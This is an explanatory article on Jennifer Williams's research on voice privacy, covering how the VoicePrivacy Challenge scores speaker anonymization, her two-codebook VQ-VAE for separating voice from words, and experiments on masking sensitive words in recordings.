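# Jennifer Williams's research on voice privacy and speaker anonymization

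## What speaker anonymization is and how it is tested

Speaker anonymization changes a recording of speech so that nobody can recognize the speaker, while keeping the words and often the emotion. A call center might use it before sending customers' calls to an outside company for analysis, or a hospital before sharing recordings of patients with researchers elsewhere. Encryption would also protect these recordings, but then nobody could listen to them, transcribe them or label them to train software. Jennifer Williams, a speech researcher at the University of Southampton, works on separating the voice from the words, hiding particular words, and measuring how much of the speaker's identity remains. Researchers mostly judge anonymization by the methods of the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a public competition.

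Speech researchers use "anonymization" for the attempt to remove a speaker's identity from a recording, even when the attempt fails, as Tomashenko, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge*. An "anonymized" recording in this literature may therefore still be traceable to its speaker, whereas lawyers use the word for data from which the identity has actually been removed.

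### Two ways to identify a speaker

A recording can identify its speaker through both the voice and the words. Williams, Pizzi and colleagues (2023), in *New Challenges for Content Privacy in Speech and Audio*, point out that someone who speaks their name, birthday, address or bank account number has revealed it however well software disguises the voice. Wording alone can also identify a speaker, even without such details. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, attacked long telephone conversations with disguised voices and found that vocabulary, syntax and turns of phrase helped to re-identify the speakers. Paraphrasing the transcript before synthesizing new speech from it was an effective defense. *SPARC* (2026), a benchmark built from podcasts by more than 12,500 speakers, tests the risk from words separately by giving the attacker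 only transcripts. Releasing shorter passages weakened the strongest attacks but did not stop them.

The VoicePrivacy organizers acknowledged from the start that full anonymization would have to alter words and background sounds as well as the voice. They chose the voice as a first step, and most research since has also focused on it.

Disguising a speaker's voice without altering the rest of the speech is hard because the same features of the sound carry both. The resonances of the vocal tract help to distinguish speakers as well as vowels, and pitch and timing carry intonation and emotion along with personal habit. One of the simplest anonymization methods shifts the resonances using a number called the McAdams coefficient, which changes how both the speaker and the vowels sound. In *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient* (2021), Patino, Tomashenko and colleagues measured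 the effect on a speech recognizer that got 8.45% of words wrong on the original recordings. The error rate rose to 13.7% with mild random shifts and to about 45% with the widest range of shifts. Retraining the recognizer on the altered speech reduced the 45% error rate to 9.6%, which showed that most of the words it had missed could still be recovered.

The opposite approach keeps only the words. Software transcribes the recording, and a synthetic voice reads the transcript aloud. According to the 2026 survey *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, this gave near-perfect anonymization in the 2024 challenge but did not preserve emotion.

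### The VoicePrivacy test, step by step

*The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) treats privacy as a game between a user, who wants to share speech, and an attacker, who wants to know who is speaking. The rules below come from that plan.

The user first passes every recording through the anonymization system, which converts it to the voice of a "pseudo-speaker". This may be an artificial voice that belongs to no real person. The system must either choose a pseudo-speaker separately for each utterance, without using any label that identifies the speaker, or use the same one for every utterance. The organizers call the anonymized recordings trial utterances.

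The attacker has other recordings, called enrollment utterances, and knows who made them. The attacker also has a copy of the anonymization system and runs the enrollment utterances through it, so that they carry the same kind of distortion as the trial utterances. Speaker verification software (ASV) then decides whether the recordings come from the same person. It turns each utterance into a list of numbers, averages the lists for each enrolled speaker, and calculates how closely the trial utterance matches that average. A score above a chosen threshold counts as "same speaker". The English test set has 29 enrolled speakers and 1,496 trial utterances by 40 speakers, which make 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs.

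The verifier can make two mistakes. It can accept a pair of different speakers (a false acceptance) or reject a pair from the same speaker (a false rejection). Raising the threshold θ makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two meet:

EER = P_fa(θ) = P_miss(θ)

P_fa is the share of different-speaker pairs that the verifier accepts, and P_miss is the share of same-speaker pairs that it rejects. This example uses invented scores for five pairs of each kind.

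| Invented scores | Same-speaker pairs | Different-speaker pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Anonymized speech | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 |

On the original speech, a threshold of 0.75 accepts no false pairs but rejects three of the five true ones (60%). At 0.55, the verifier rejects one true pair (score 0.30) and accepts one false pair (score 0.65), so both error rates, and therefore the EER, are 20%. On the anonymized speech, the scores overlap more. The two rates meet at a threshold of about 0.48, where the verifier rejects two true pairs and accepts two false ones, giving an EER of 40%. A high EER means better privacy for the user, because near 50% the attacker is guessing.

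The EER is calculated across all speakers, so it can hide large differences between them, some of which have nothing to do with the voice. The test speech comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) gives EERs for individual readers after software had transcribed their speech and a synthetic voice had read out the transcripts. One reader's EER was 33.5%, while that of another, who was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), was 7.9%. Readers whose books had a more distinctive mix of speech sounds tended to be easier to identify, so some of the identifying information in the test comes from the text.

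Two further scores measure what is left for the user. A speech recognizer transcribes the trial utterances, and the word error rate (WER) compares its output with the true text:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

If the speech recognizer gets one word wrong and leaves one out when transcribing a ten-word sentence, the word error rate (WER) is 20%. The recognizer was trained only on ordinary speech, so a system whose output sounds unlike ordinary speech gets a higher WER.

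An emotion recognizer is used to test how well anonymized speech preserves emotion. It labels recordings of ten actors as neutral, sad, angry or happy. The recall for an emotion is the share of its recordings that the recognizer labels correctly, and the unweighted average recall (UAR) is the mean of the four recalls. Equal weighting prevents a common emotion from dominating the score. A recognizer that labeled every recording neutral would have a UAR of 25%, because its recall would be 100% for one emotion and zero for the other three. The six baseline systems that the organizers supplied in 2024 preserved emotion much less well than words. Their UARs were between 36% and 53%, against 71% for the original recordings, while their WERs were between 2.9% and 10%, against 1.85% for the original speech.

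A submission must reach a minimum EER of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and the organizers rank the systems at each level separately by WER and by UAR.

Two baseline systems in *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, show where the conflict between these scores comes from. Both transcribe the speech and synthesize it in a new voice. The first keeps the pitch, loudness and timing of the original, with some changes, while the second has the synthesizer estimate them from the text. Averaged over four languages, the EER was 11.8% for the first system and 40.5% for the second, which suggests that melody and rhythm alone reveal a good deal about a speaker's identity. The UAR fell from 29.0% to 24.8%, about what guessing among four emotions would give. However, the second system preserved the words better, with a WER of 22.0% against 31.0%, so a gain in privacy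 does not always reduce intelligibility.

### How much the attacker knows

An EER describes a contest, and it can change a great deal with the attacker while the anonymization stays the same. In their account of the 2020 challenge, Tomashenko and colleagues distinguish three attackers:

- The ignorant attacker does not know that anyone has altered the trial utterances, and compares them with ordinary recordings.
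- The lazy-informed attacker anonymizes the enrollment recordings as well, but uses a verifier trained on ordinary speech.
- The semi-informed attacker also anonymizes a large body of training speech and retrains the verifier on it, so that the verifier learns which traces of identity survive.

Even the semi-informed attacker does not know which pseudo-speaker the user drew. This matters because earlier experiments showed that attackers with enrollment speech in the same pseudo-voices could identify people as well as if the speech had not been anonymized.

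Patino and colleagues' experiments show the effect of retraining. On untouched speech their verifier had an EER of 3.3%. The main baseline of 2020, known as B1, replaces the numerical profile of the speaker's voice with an average of 100 other people's profiles, drawn at random from the 200 least like the original. Against a lazy-informed attacker it reached 32.3%. Once the attacker retrained the verifier, the figure fell to 13.7%. (Patino and colleagues call both attackers "semi-informed"; the names here follow the challenge.)

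The McAdams method did worse in a later test. In the 2021 experiments, a retrained verifier had an EER of 37.5% against the method's widest random setting, which looked like strong protection. In 2024, the organizers used the same range of settings as a baseline and tested it against a newer verifier. The EER was 4.5%, compared with 4.6% for untouched speech, so the method gave speakers no measurable protection. The newer verifier may not account for the whole fall, because the 2024 test also drew a new distortion for every utterance and used only LibriSpeech.

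The 2024 attacker was not the strongest possible either. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025), which introduced a companion contest for building attacks, lists things that attacker did not use, including similarities in what people said and better verifier designs. For 2026, the organizers supplied a verifier that had already been trained on about 9,000 hours of speech converted from one voice to another before it was retrained on the anonymized speech. Under the new rules, the EER of baseline B5 fell from 34.3% to 21.3%, and that of B4 fell from 30.3% to 14.3%. The drops are probably due in part to the 2026 test also comparing women with men, since such pairs are usually easier to tell apart. Every EER in this field, including Williams's, measures privacy against one particular attacker, and a better attacker would lower it.

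### Four editions of the challenge

The VoicePrivacy initiative began in 2020, and its first challenge established shared data, attackers and scores, and included listening tests. Each speaker had to keep one distinct pseudo-voice throughout, as a conversation would require, and the organizers tried the semi-informed attacker only in a later analysis. In 2022 they made that attacker official, required systems to preserve intonation, and began ranking systems within bands of privacy. The 2024 edition required systems to preserve emotion instead of intonation and to choose a pseudo-speaker separately for each utterance, and it dropped the listening tests. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) analyze the 36 systems built for it. The 2026 edition has two tracks, one that continues the English task with the stronger attacker and one that requires a single system to anonymize French, Spanish,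 English and German.

### Williams and the VoicePrivacy community

Williams came to speech technology from linguistics, with a first degree in applied linguistics and a master's in computational linguistics. She spent five years on the technical staff of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American research center, where she built prototypes of text and speech technology. She then did a doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, finished in 2021, on disentanglement, which means storing different kinds of information in speech, such as voice and words, in separate representations. She applied the idea to privacy, voice conversion, speech synthesis and the detection of faked voices. The University of Southampton's *Dr Jennifer Williams* page from 2022 lists her as a postdoctoral research fellow, and she is now an assistant professor there.

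She is connected to the challenge mainly through her co-authors. Her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Jennifer Williams 0001*, lists papers from 2020 and 2021 with Junichi Yamagishi, including the 2021 work on codebook models. Yamagishi, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, has helped to write the evaluation plan for every edition of the challenge. Paul-Gauthier Noé, a co-author of the 2020 plan and results, wrote two papers with her about hiding spoken content, in 2023 and 2024. Natalia Tomashenko, lead author of the organizers' main reports up to 2024, worked with her that year on a study of how anonymization succeeds or fails for different speakers. The page lists no paper with Jean-François Bonastre, another of the 2020 organizers.

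Williams has also held office in the special interest group on Security and Privacy in Speech Communication of the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA). Her University of Southampton profile lists her as chair, but this appears to be out of date, since ISCA's *SIG SPSC* page lists Ingo Siegert as chair for 2025–2027 and Williams as a member of the advisory board. The group overlaps with the challenge. Yamagishi and Bonastre sit on the group's steering board, and its symposium shared an event with the challenge workshop in 2022 and 2024. But Williams's role in the group did not make her an organizer of the challenge, and she is not an author of any of the four evaluation plans.

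## Separating the voice from the words with two codebooks

If software could store a speaker's voice separately from the words, anonymization would only have to replace the voice. Williams worked toward this during her doctorate. She began with x-vectors, numerical profiles that speaker verification software computes from whole utterances. In *Disentangling style factors from speaker representations* (2019), Williams and King showed that these profiles contain information about speaking style or emotion as well as identity, and trained a network to put the two in separate parts of a new representation. In a two-page outline of her thesis, *End-to-End Signal Factorization for Speech* (2020), Williams proposed separating who is speaking, what they say and how they say it, directly from the recording. She named voice privacy as one use. She planned to stack several copies of a network called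 a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), each storing a different kind of information.

### How a VQ-VAE compresses speech

A VQ-VAE compresses a signal into entries from a learned list, called the codebook, and rebuilds the signal from them. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the design. An encoder network first converts the waveform into a shorter sequence of vectors. The model replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, whose index number is called a code. A decoder network then rebuilds the waveform from the chosen entries and a speaker label.

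Because the label supplies the voice, the codes can in principle leave it out, and changing the label should give the same words in another voice. Van den Oord and colleagues tried this on VCTK, a collection of English sentences read aloud by about 110 people with various accents. They offered the converted samples as evidence that the codes no longer contained the speaker's identity, but did not test whether software could still identify the speaker from the codes.

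Training minimizes a loss with three terms, which Williams, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Phone and Speaker Representations in a Semi-Supervised VQ-VAE Paradigm*, write as:

L = L_R + α L_VQ + β L_C

L_R = −log p(x | z_q(x))

L_VQ = ‖sg[z_e(x)] − e‖²

L_C = ‖z_e(x) − sg[e]‖²

Here x is the waveform, z_e(x) is the encoder's output, e is the nearest codebook entry, and z_q(x) is what the decoder receives after the replacement. α and β weight the last two terms. The operator sg ("stop gradient") makes training treat whatever is inside the brackets as fixed.

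The reconstruction loss L_R trains the encoder and decoder, and is small when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original waveform. Choosing the nearest codebook entry is an abrupt jump with no useful gradient (the direction in which to adjust a network to reduce its loss), so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. This bypasses the codebook, so a separate term, L_VQ, moves the chosen entry toward the encoder's output. The commitment loss L_C moves the encoder's output toward the entry. Without it, the outputs could grow indefinitely while the entries lagged behind.

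Suppose a codebook has three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances from this output to the entries are 0.85, 0.05 and 1.45, so the decoder receives (1, 0). L_VQ and L_C both equal 0.05, but minimizing L_VQ moves the entry toward (0.9, 0.2), while minimizing L_C moves the encoder's output toward (1, 0).

### Adding a codebook for the speaker

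A speaker label works only for people in the training data, so a model that handles new speakers has to infer their voices from the recordings.

Zhao, Li and colleagues, including Williams, had already built a VQ-VAE with two encoders and two codebooks, the second for pitch. They described it in *Improved Prosody from Learned F0 Codebook Representations for VQ-VAE Speech Waveform Reconstruction* (2020). Twenty-one Japanese listeners preferred the model's speech to the original design's in 92.3% of comparisons. Williams then led a project that built on the same software but used the second codebook for the speaker instead of pitch. She and her co-authors presented the result in 2021 at ICASSP, a signal processing conference.

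Their model sends the waveform to both encoders. The phone encoder shortens a recording of 16,000 samples a second by a factor of 64, which gives 250 phone codes a second, each from a codebook of 512 entries. The speaker encoder averages its output over the whole utterance, passes the average through two more layers, and chooses a single speaker code from a codebook of 256 entries. Averaging discards the order of the sounds, so the speaker code can carry little information about the words. The decoder is WaveRNN, a network that generates a waveform one sample at a time, using the samples it has already produced. It receives the changing phone entries and the constant speaker entry.

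With two codebooks, the loss becomes:

L = L_R + α (L_VQ,phone + L_C,phone) + β (L_VQ,speaker + L_C,speaker)

This formula does not force the second codebook to represent speakers. When Williams and colleagues trained the model without labels, the model gave every speaker the same code.

Researchers call this failure codebook collapse. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) trace it to the encoder's continual change during training. Selected entries move with the encoder, while the others stay where they were and fall out of use. One common remedy, which *NSVQ* (2026) lists among several, is to overwrite unused entries with recent encoder outputs.

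Williams and her co-authors turned to speaker labels instead. They attached a classifier to the speaker encoder to identify the training speaker, and added the classifier's error to the loss. For this error, they tried both the ordinary softmax loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct speaker a low probability, and a variant called angular softmax.

In two further versions, they attached a second classifier to the phone encoder and trained it to identify the speaker from the encoder's output. A gradient reversal layer between the two flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder. Training updates the classifier to reduce its own loss, L_adv, and the phone encoder to reduce L − λL_adv, where λ sets the weight given to the classifier's loss. This trains the encoder to produce output from which the classifier cannot identify the speaker. Only training requires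 speaker labels, so the finished model can process recordings of new speakers without them.

### How well the model rebuilds speech

Williams and colleagues trained on 100 VCTK speakers and held out 10. They tested four combinations of familiar and new speakers and texts, each with 10 speakers and 8 utterances per speaker. They measured WER with a commercial speech recognizer. The labeled versions in this table used the ordinary softmax loss.

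| WER (%) | Familiar speaker, familiar text | Familiar speaker, new text | New speaker, familiar text | New speaker, new text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural speech | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Original VQ-VAE | 40.4 | 49.1 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| Two codebooks, no labels | 83.8 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 74.5 | 82.1 |
| Two codebooks, speaker labels | 25.8 | 40.2 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
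| Speaker labels and gradient reversal | 26.3 | 34.9 | 22.5 | 26.8 | 27.6 |

The best version more than halved the average error of the original model, though the recognizer still got about three times as many words wrong as in natural speech. The team also compared x-vectors of the original and rebuilt recordings to measure how well the voice was preserved, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For new speakers, similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.89 on familiar texts and from 0.46 to 0.90 on new ones. For familiar speakers, it fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.89.

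Some of the gain for new speakers came from the design of the comparison, because the original model has no label for a speaker it wasn't trained on. Some of the improvement for familiar speakers could come from extra training, because the two-codebook versions started from the finished original model and trained for up to another 800,000 steps.

The benefit of gradient reversal is less certain than it appears from the table. It lowered the average WER by 3.5 points with the ordinary softmax loss, but with angular softmax it raised the WER slightly, from 33.5% to 33.7%.

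Williams and her co-authors also tested the two kinds of code separately. For the speaker codes they used diarization, the task of marking who speaks when. They joined VCTK recordings into files with two speakers and three turns, and computed a speaker code for each two-second stretch. The best version mislabeled 31.9% of the time on average, compared with 35.8% for a standard system based on x-vectors. However, the x-vector system did better on familiar texts (24.3% against 32.2% for familiar speakers, and 27.4% against 30.5% for new ones) and did worse only on new texts. The comparison also favored the codes, because the team used reference recordings to find out which code belonged to each speaker, while the x-vector system had to group the stretches itself.

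To test the phone codes, the team trained a small recognizer to turn them into speech sounds, using TIMIT, another collection of read English. The collapsed model without speaker labels had an error rate of 42.1%. Only one of the four labeled versions beat it, by 0.2 points, and that version did not use gradient reversal. The original VQ-VAE did better than all of them, at 40.9%. The speaker codebook made the model much better at rebuilding speech from unfamiliar speakers, but there is little sign that it made the phone codes a cleaner record of the words.

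### Making new voices from speaker codes

A simple way to disguise a voice with a model that has a speaker code is to keep the phone codes, replace the speaker code, and decode the result. Williams, Fong and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Exploring Disentanglement with Multilingual and Monolingual VQ-VAE*, using the VCTK model and a version adapted to English, French, German and Italian. They also created voices that matched no existing code by averaging the vectors of two speaker entries, and ran a first experiment in hiding chosen words.

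The replacement voice need not match any real person, because the speaker codes do not always correspond to individual training speakers. In this respect it resembles the pseudo-speaker of the VoicePrivacy Challenge. Averaging could create more voices from a small set.

Twenty listeners rated how natural the English samples sounded, from 1 to 5. Natural VCTK speech scored 4.0, and speech rebuilt with its own codes scored 3.3. With a replacement speaker code the score was between 2.3 and 2.5, and with an average of two codes it was 2.4. Replacing the speaker code may therefore have lowered the score by almost a full point, but averaging didn't lower it further. If the phone codes were independent of the voice, replacing the speaker code should have little effect on the score, so the drop could mean that the phone codes still fit the original speaker best.

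The multilingual model's results do not support that reading. Its English speech scored 1.6 with the original codes and between 2.4 and 2.6 after a swap or mix, and its German also improved. The test of rebuilt speech used only six samples per language, and the authors call their experiments small proofs of concept, so differences of this size may not be reliable.

Listeners also judged whether pairs of samples had the same speaker. Their answers were inconsistent for two of the VCTK codes, 67 and 242, so changing the code does not always produce a clearly different voice.

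The models also offered few voices. The VCTK model used only 18 of its 256 speaker codes for about 110 speakers, and the multilingual model used 11 codes for 36 speakers. Labels had prevented the total collapse seen in the first version, but several people still shared each code. Williams and colleagues recommended letting a model add and remove codebook entries during training.

### How much of the voice the phone codes may keep

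Neither paper tests whether swapping the speaker code hides the speaker's identity. In the ICASSP experiments, the model scores better when it preserves the voice, since a high x-vector similarity means that software still recognizes the speaker. In the listening tests, people judge whether two synthetic samples sound alike. A privacy test would measure whether an attacker can still match a recording with a new speaker code to the original person, which depends on what information about the speaker remains in the phone codes.

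They have ample room for it. A code chosen from N entries can carry at most log₂ N bits:

Speaker code: log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits per utterance

Phone codes: 250 × log₂ 512 = 250 × 9 = 2,250 bits per second

Telling 110 speakers apart takes about 6.8 bits. The speaker code alone cannot carry that much, but one second of phone codes can carry more than 300 times as much. The VCTK model used only 170 phone codes, which lowers the maximum to about 1,850 bits a second. Speech has ten to fifteen sounds a second, drawn from about 40 possibilities, so the sounds themselves need only roughly 50 to 80 bits a second.

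The reconstruction loss encourages the use of spare capacity in the phone codes, though that capacity alone does not prove that they contain the speaker's identity. The speaker code is constant over an utterance, so changes in pitch, rhythm and details of pronunciation must reach the decoder through the phone codes. The high similarity scores also suggest that the phone codes carry information about the speaker. With about six speakers per speaker code, a similarity near 0.9 means either that people who share a code have similar x-vectors or that the phone codes supply part of the voice.

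Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019) found evidence on the other side in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*. They also gave the decoder the speaker's identity, then trained classifiers on the codes. Accuracy was close to zero for the speaker and close to 50% for gender, which is about chance. But their encoder received features that discard most of the pitch, and at the default settings it produced 50 codes a second of 14 bits each, or 700 bits a second. Williams's model received the full waveform and had three times the capacity.

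Her model also used gradient reversal to remove speaker information from the phone codes. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, found that this method can succeed against the classifier used in training without making new speakers harder to recognize. When they applied it to a speech recognizer, a classifier's accuracy at identifying known speakers fell from 46.3% to 2.5%. But a verifier's EER on new speakers also fell, from 23.1% to 19.6%, which means those speakers became slightly easier to recognize. The ICASSP paper reports neither measurement for the phone codes.

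An attack on a related design gives some idea of how well a codebook can hide a speaker's identity. In *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?*, Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022) put a codebook inside a speech recognizer, converted all speech to one target voice, and let the attacker retrain the verifier on the converted speech. On VCTK, the EER was 10.8% without a codebook, 22.9% with 256 entries and 30.0% with 64. The WER rose from 19.1% without a codebook to 24.1% with 256 entries and 29.1% with 64. Quantization thus reduced intelligibility and hid part of the speaker's identity, even though this recognizer's training on transcripts favored keeping only the words more strongly than the training of Williams's model did.

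Pitch carried some of the remaining information about the speaker. In a version with a stronger recognizer, adding noise to the pitch raised the EER from 28.0% to 40.8% and barely changed the WER. Champion and colleagues could do this because their system handled pitch separately. Williams's two-codebook model had no separate channel for pitch, although she and her co-authors planned to add one.

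The broadest comparison is Torres, Roebel and Obin's *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (September 2026). They trained a speech generator on each of several representations and gave it no other information about the speaker, so any trace of the original voice in the output must have come from the representation. For their VQ-VAE, the EER ranged from 12.8% with 1,024 codes to 20.3% with 64, and a classifier identified the speaker's gender about 99% of the time. When they trained a similar network to transcribe speech instead of rebuilding its input, the EER was between 46% and 48%, close to guessing. They concluded that a codebook removes the speaker's identity only when the training goal also favors the words.

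This counts against relying on a VQ-VAE for privacy, but their model differs from Williams's in ways that could make hers either better or worse at protecting it.

| | Williams and colleagues (ICASSP) | Torres and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rebuilds | The waveform | Features from HuBERT, a pretrained speech network |
| Codes per second | 250 | 50 |
| Maximum capacity | 2,250 bits a second | 400 bits a second with 256 codes |
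| Separate speaker code | Yes | No |
| Speaker labels in training | Yes, in four versions | No |
| Gradient reversal | Yes, in two versions | No |

The model of Torres and colleagues had to put the voice into its only set of codes, because the decoder had no other source for it. Williams's decoder received a speaker code, so her phone codes needed to carry less of that information. But they had more than five times the capacity, and her decoder had to reproduce the waveform in detail. The 2026 figures also understate the leakage, as Torres and colleagues acknowledge, since a better generator or verifier might recover more. Their verifier compared the output with ordinary recordings and was not retrained on generated speech, so it was closer to the ignorant attacker than to the semi-informed one.

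Newer speech codecs, which compress recordings for transmission or for use in language models, share Williams's division between one constant description of the speaker and a stream of changing codes. In *SDP-Codec*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained classifiers to identify the speaker from the changing codes alone. Accuracy ranged from 4.45% for their own codec to 46.1% for MSRCodec. For MSRCodec, accuracy was 15.2% using only the stream meant for content and 39.4% after adding the stream for pitch and rhythm. Encoding the voice separately therefore does not keep it out of the other codes. Kim and Nam's codec limits the leak by using a small codebook and removing each speaker's usual pitch level and range before encoding intonation.

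## Hiding chosen words in a recording

If a medical recording contains the sentence "My name is James Smith and I have severe depression," changing the voice would hide neither the name nor the illness, as Williams, Pizzi and colleagues point out in *Exploratory Evaluation of Speech Content Masking* (2024). Williams is the first author of four papers on content masking, which makes chosen words unintelligible and leaves the rest of the recording usable. Two of the papers report small experiments, and the other two discuss uses and evaluation.

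Broadcasters mask words with a bleep. Williams, Yamagishi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Speech Content Privacy*, object that a bleep interrupts the listener and loses the speaker's voice. They consider uses such as court testimony, emergency calls, speech databases, and screen readers that read private messages aloud to blind people in public. For some of these, it might be better to turn the sensitive phrase into something like mumbling in the speaker's own voice.

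### Changing the codes for a word

Williams and her co-authors first tried this in their 2021 paper on swapping speaker codes, using the English two-codebook model. The model's phone codes follow the order of the sounds, so a stretch of codes corresponds to a stretch of words. Masking takes four steps:

1. Alignment software matches the recording to its transcript and finds when each word starts and ends.
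2. These times identify the phone codes to change. At 250 codes a second, if "James Smith" lasted from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, it would occupy the 201st to the 400th code.
3. The masking program replaces those codes with codes for noise, deletes them, or reverses their order.
4. The decoder rebuilds the waveform from the altered phone codes and the original speaker code.

The replacement codes come from speech-shaped noise, which has the frequencies and rhythm of speech but no words. The team passed this noise through the encoder and took a random stretch of the resulting codes, matching the length of the phrase they wanted to hide. They added deletion in the 2024 study.

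Both experiments started from known target words and an accurate transcript. A working system would first have to find the sensitive words, and any name it missed would stay audible.

### Which masks can be undone

Deleting the codes or replacing them with noise removes them permanently. Reversing their order keeps them all, so a listener could recover the phrase by playing it backwards.

Adding noise on top of speech, instead of replacing the speech with noise, also leaves some of the speech recoverable. In *Revisiting Speech Content Privacy*, Williams and colleagues masked a phrase both ways and then applied a noise-removal technique called an ideal binary mask. The phrase scored higher on a standard measure of intelligibility when noise had been added to it than when noise had replaced it. They demonstrated this on only one sentence, and the technique compares the noisy signal with the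 clean original, which an attacker would not have.

A permanent mask suits a database that its owner will share with outsiders. A reversible one could protect a call in transit, or a sensitive database on its way to an authorized recipient. In their later position paper, Williams and colleagues add that a reversible mask would need a "key". Masking by reversal uses no key, so it is a poor choice for either purpose because anyone who guessed the method could undo it.

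### The first trial

The 2021 trial had 16 examples, made from two sentences that a man and a woman each read. In each example, Williams and colleagues masked one of two phrases in the sentence, using either noise or reversal. They told listeners that one or more words were missing, but not which, and asked whether the voice stayed the same throughout. Listeners answered yes 64% to 78% of the time, depending on the mask and the phrase. They slightly preferred noise to reversal.

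A commercial speech recognizer had a word error rate of 24% on the natural recordings and between 47% and 68% on the masked ones. The average was 57% for noise and 57.5% for reversal. Masking the second phrase in each sentence gave a higher error rate than masking the first, but the second phrase was also longer (three or four words, compared with two), so the effects of position and length cannot be separated.

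Williams and her co-authors could not tell whether the rise in word error rate came from the masking itself or from damage to the other words. Resynthesis probably also contributed, since the model's rebuilt speech had produced far more errors than natural speech in Williams's earlier tests. The trial had no recordings resynthesized without masking for comparison.

### Separating the mask from the resynthesis

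In the 2024 study, Williams and her co-authors made that comparison with nine VCTK speakers whose speech was not in the model's training data. They masked words at the start, middle or end of sentences with noise, deletion or reversal, both in the phone codes and directly in the natural waveform. Masking the waveform shows what masking would do if resynthesis were perfect. Four speech recognizers then transcribed the results. The reference transcripts left out the masked words, so a recognizer that omitted those words and transcribed the rest correctly would have an error rate of 0%.

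| WER (%) | Natural, no mask | Natural, deletion | Natural, reversal | Resynthesized, no mask | Resynthesized, deletion | Resynthesized, reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain, recurrent language model | 13.9 | 20.6 | 37.5 | 47.5 | 65.2 | 78.3 |
| SpeechBrain, transformer language model | 10.5 | 17.2 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 59.0 | 75.4 |
| Whisper base | 4.15 | 10.5 | 32.2 | 47.7 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
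| Whisper medium | 1.24 | 7.72 | 24.7 | 32.3 | 55.3 | 69.1 |

With Whisper medium, the best of the four, deleting words from natural speech added about 6 points to the word error rate, while resynthesis alone added 31. Masking also did more harm to resynthesized speech than to natural speech, with deletion adding another 23 points. One possible reason is that the decoder uses earlier audio samples to generate each new one, so a disruption in the middle of a sentence can affect the sound that follows.

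On natural speech, the difference between noise and deletion was not statistically significant. Reversal was clearly worse, perhaps because reversed speech still sounds like speech and a recognizer transcribes it as words. The true error rates for noise and reversal were probably higher than reported. Recognizers sometimes repeated a word five or more times, mostly with these two masks, and the researchers dropped any transcript more than 30 characters longer than the reference.

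They also used speaker verification to check whether the speaker was still recognizable, as should be the case after content masking, so a low EER is better here. The EER was 0.04% on natural speech and at most 0.27% when that speech was masked. Resynthesis without any mask raised it to 16.75%, and masking the phone codes raised it to between 19.7% and 23.9%. Nine speakers are too few to rank the masks, but the codec (the encoder and decoder together) plainly damaged the voice more than the masks did.

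Williams and colleagues do not present the VQ-VAE as the best way to mask speech. By their figures, someone who only needs to remove a name from a recording is better off cutting it from the waveform. The VQ-VAE's codes would be useful where speech is already compressed in that form, or where having a mumble in the speaker's voice is worth the loss of quality. The 2024 study did not have listeners judge the benefit of the mumble.

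### Counting masking errors

Word error rate (WER) is a poor measure of masking because it gives the same weight to an error that exposes the speaker and one that is only a nuisance. If a ten-word sentence has two words to hide, the reference transcript contains the other eight. If the mask fails and the recognizer transcribes the hidden word "James", that one insertion gives a WER of 12.5%. If the mask works but the recognizer misses a harmless word nearby, that one deletion also gives a WER of 12.5%.

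*Revisiting Speech Content Privacy* contains a proposal for a measure that keeps the two apart, the mask error rate (MER):

MER = (α FN + β FP) / (TN + TP + FN + FP)

FN is the number of sensitive words left audible, and FP is the number of harmless words masked by mistake. TP and TN are the numbers of words correctly masked and correctly left alone, so the denominator is the total number of words. The penalties α and β let the user treat exposing a sensitive word as a more serious error than masking a harmless one.

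Suppose a recording has 20 words, three of them sensitive. The system misses one of the three and masks two harmless words, so FN = 1, FP = 2, TP = 2 and TN = 15. With penalties of 5 and 1:

MER = (5 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 20 = 0.35

If every penalty were 1, the score would be 0.15. Dividing by length is a weakness for privacy, because one exposed name adds 0.25 to this recording's score but only 0.025 to the score of a 200-word recording, even though the name is equally exposed in both.

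In the position paper, Williams and different co-authors also objected that nobody had used the measure in an actual task and that it covers only words, not laughter, crying or background sounds that could also identify someone. The 2024 study did not use the measure either.

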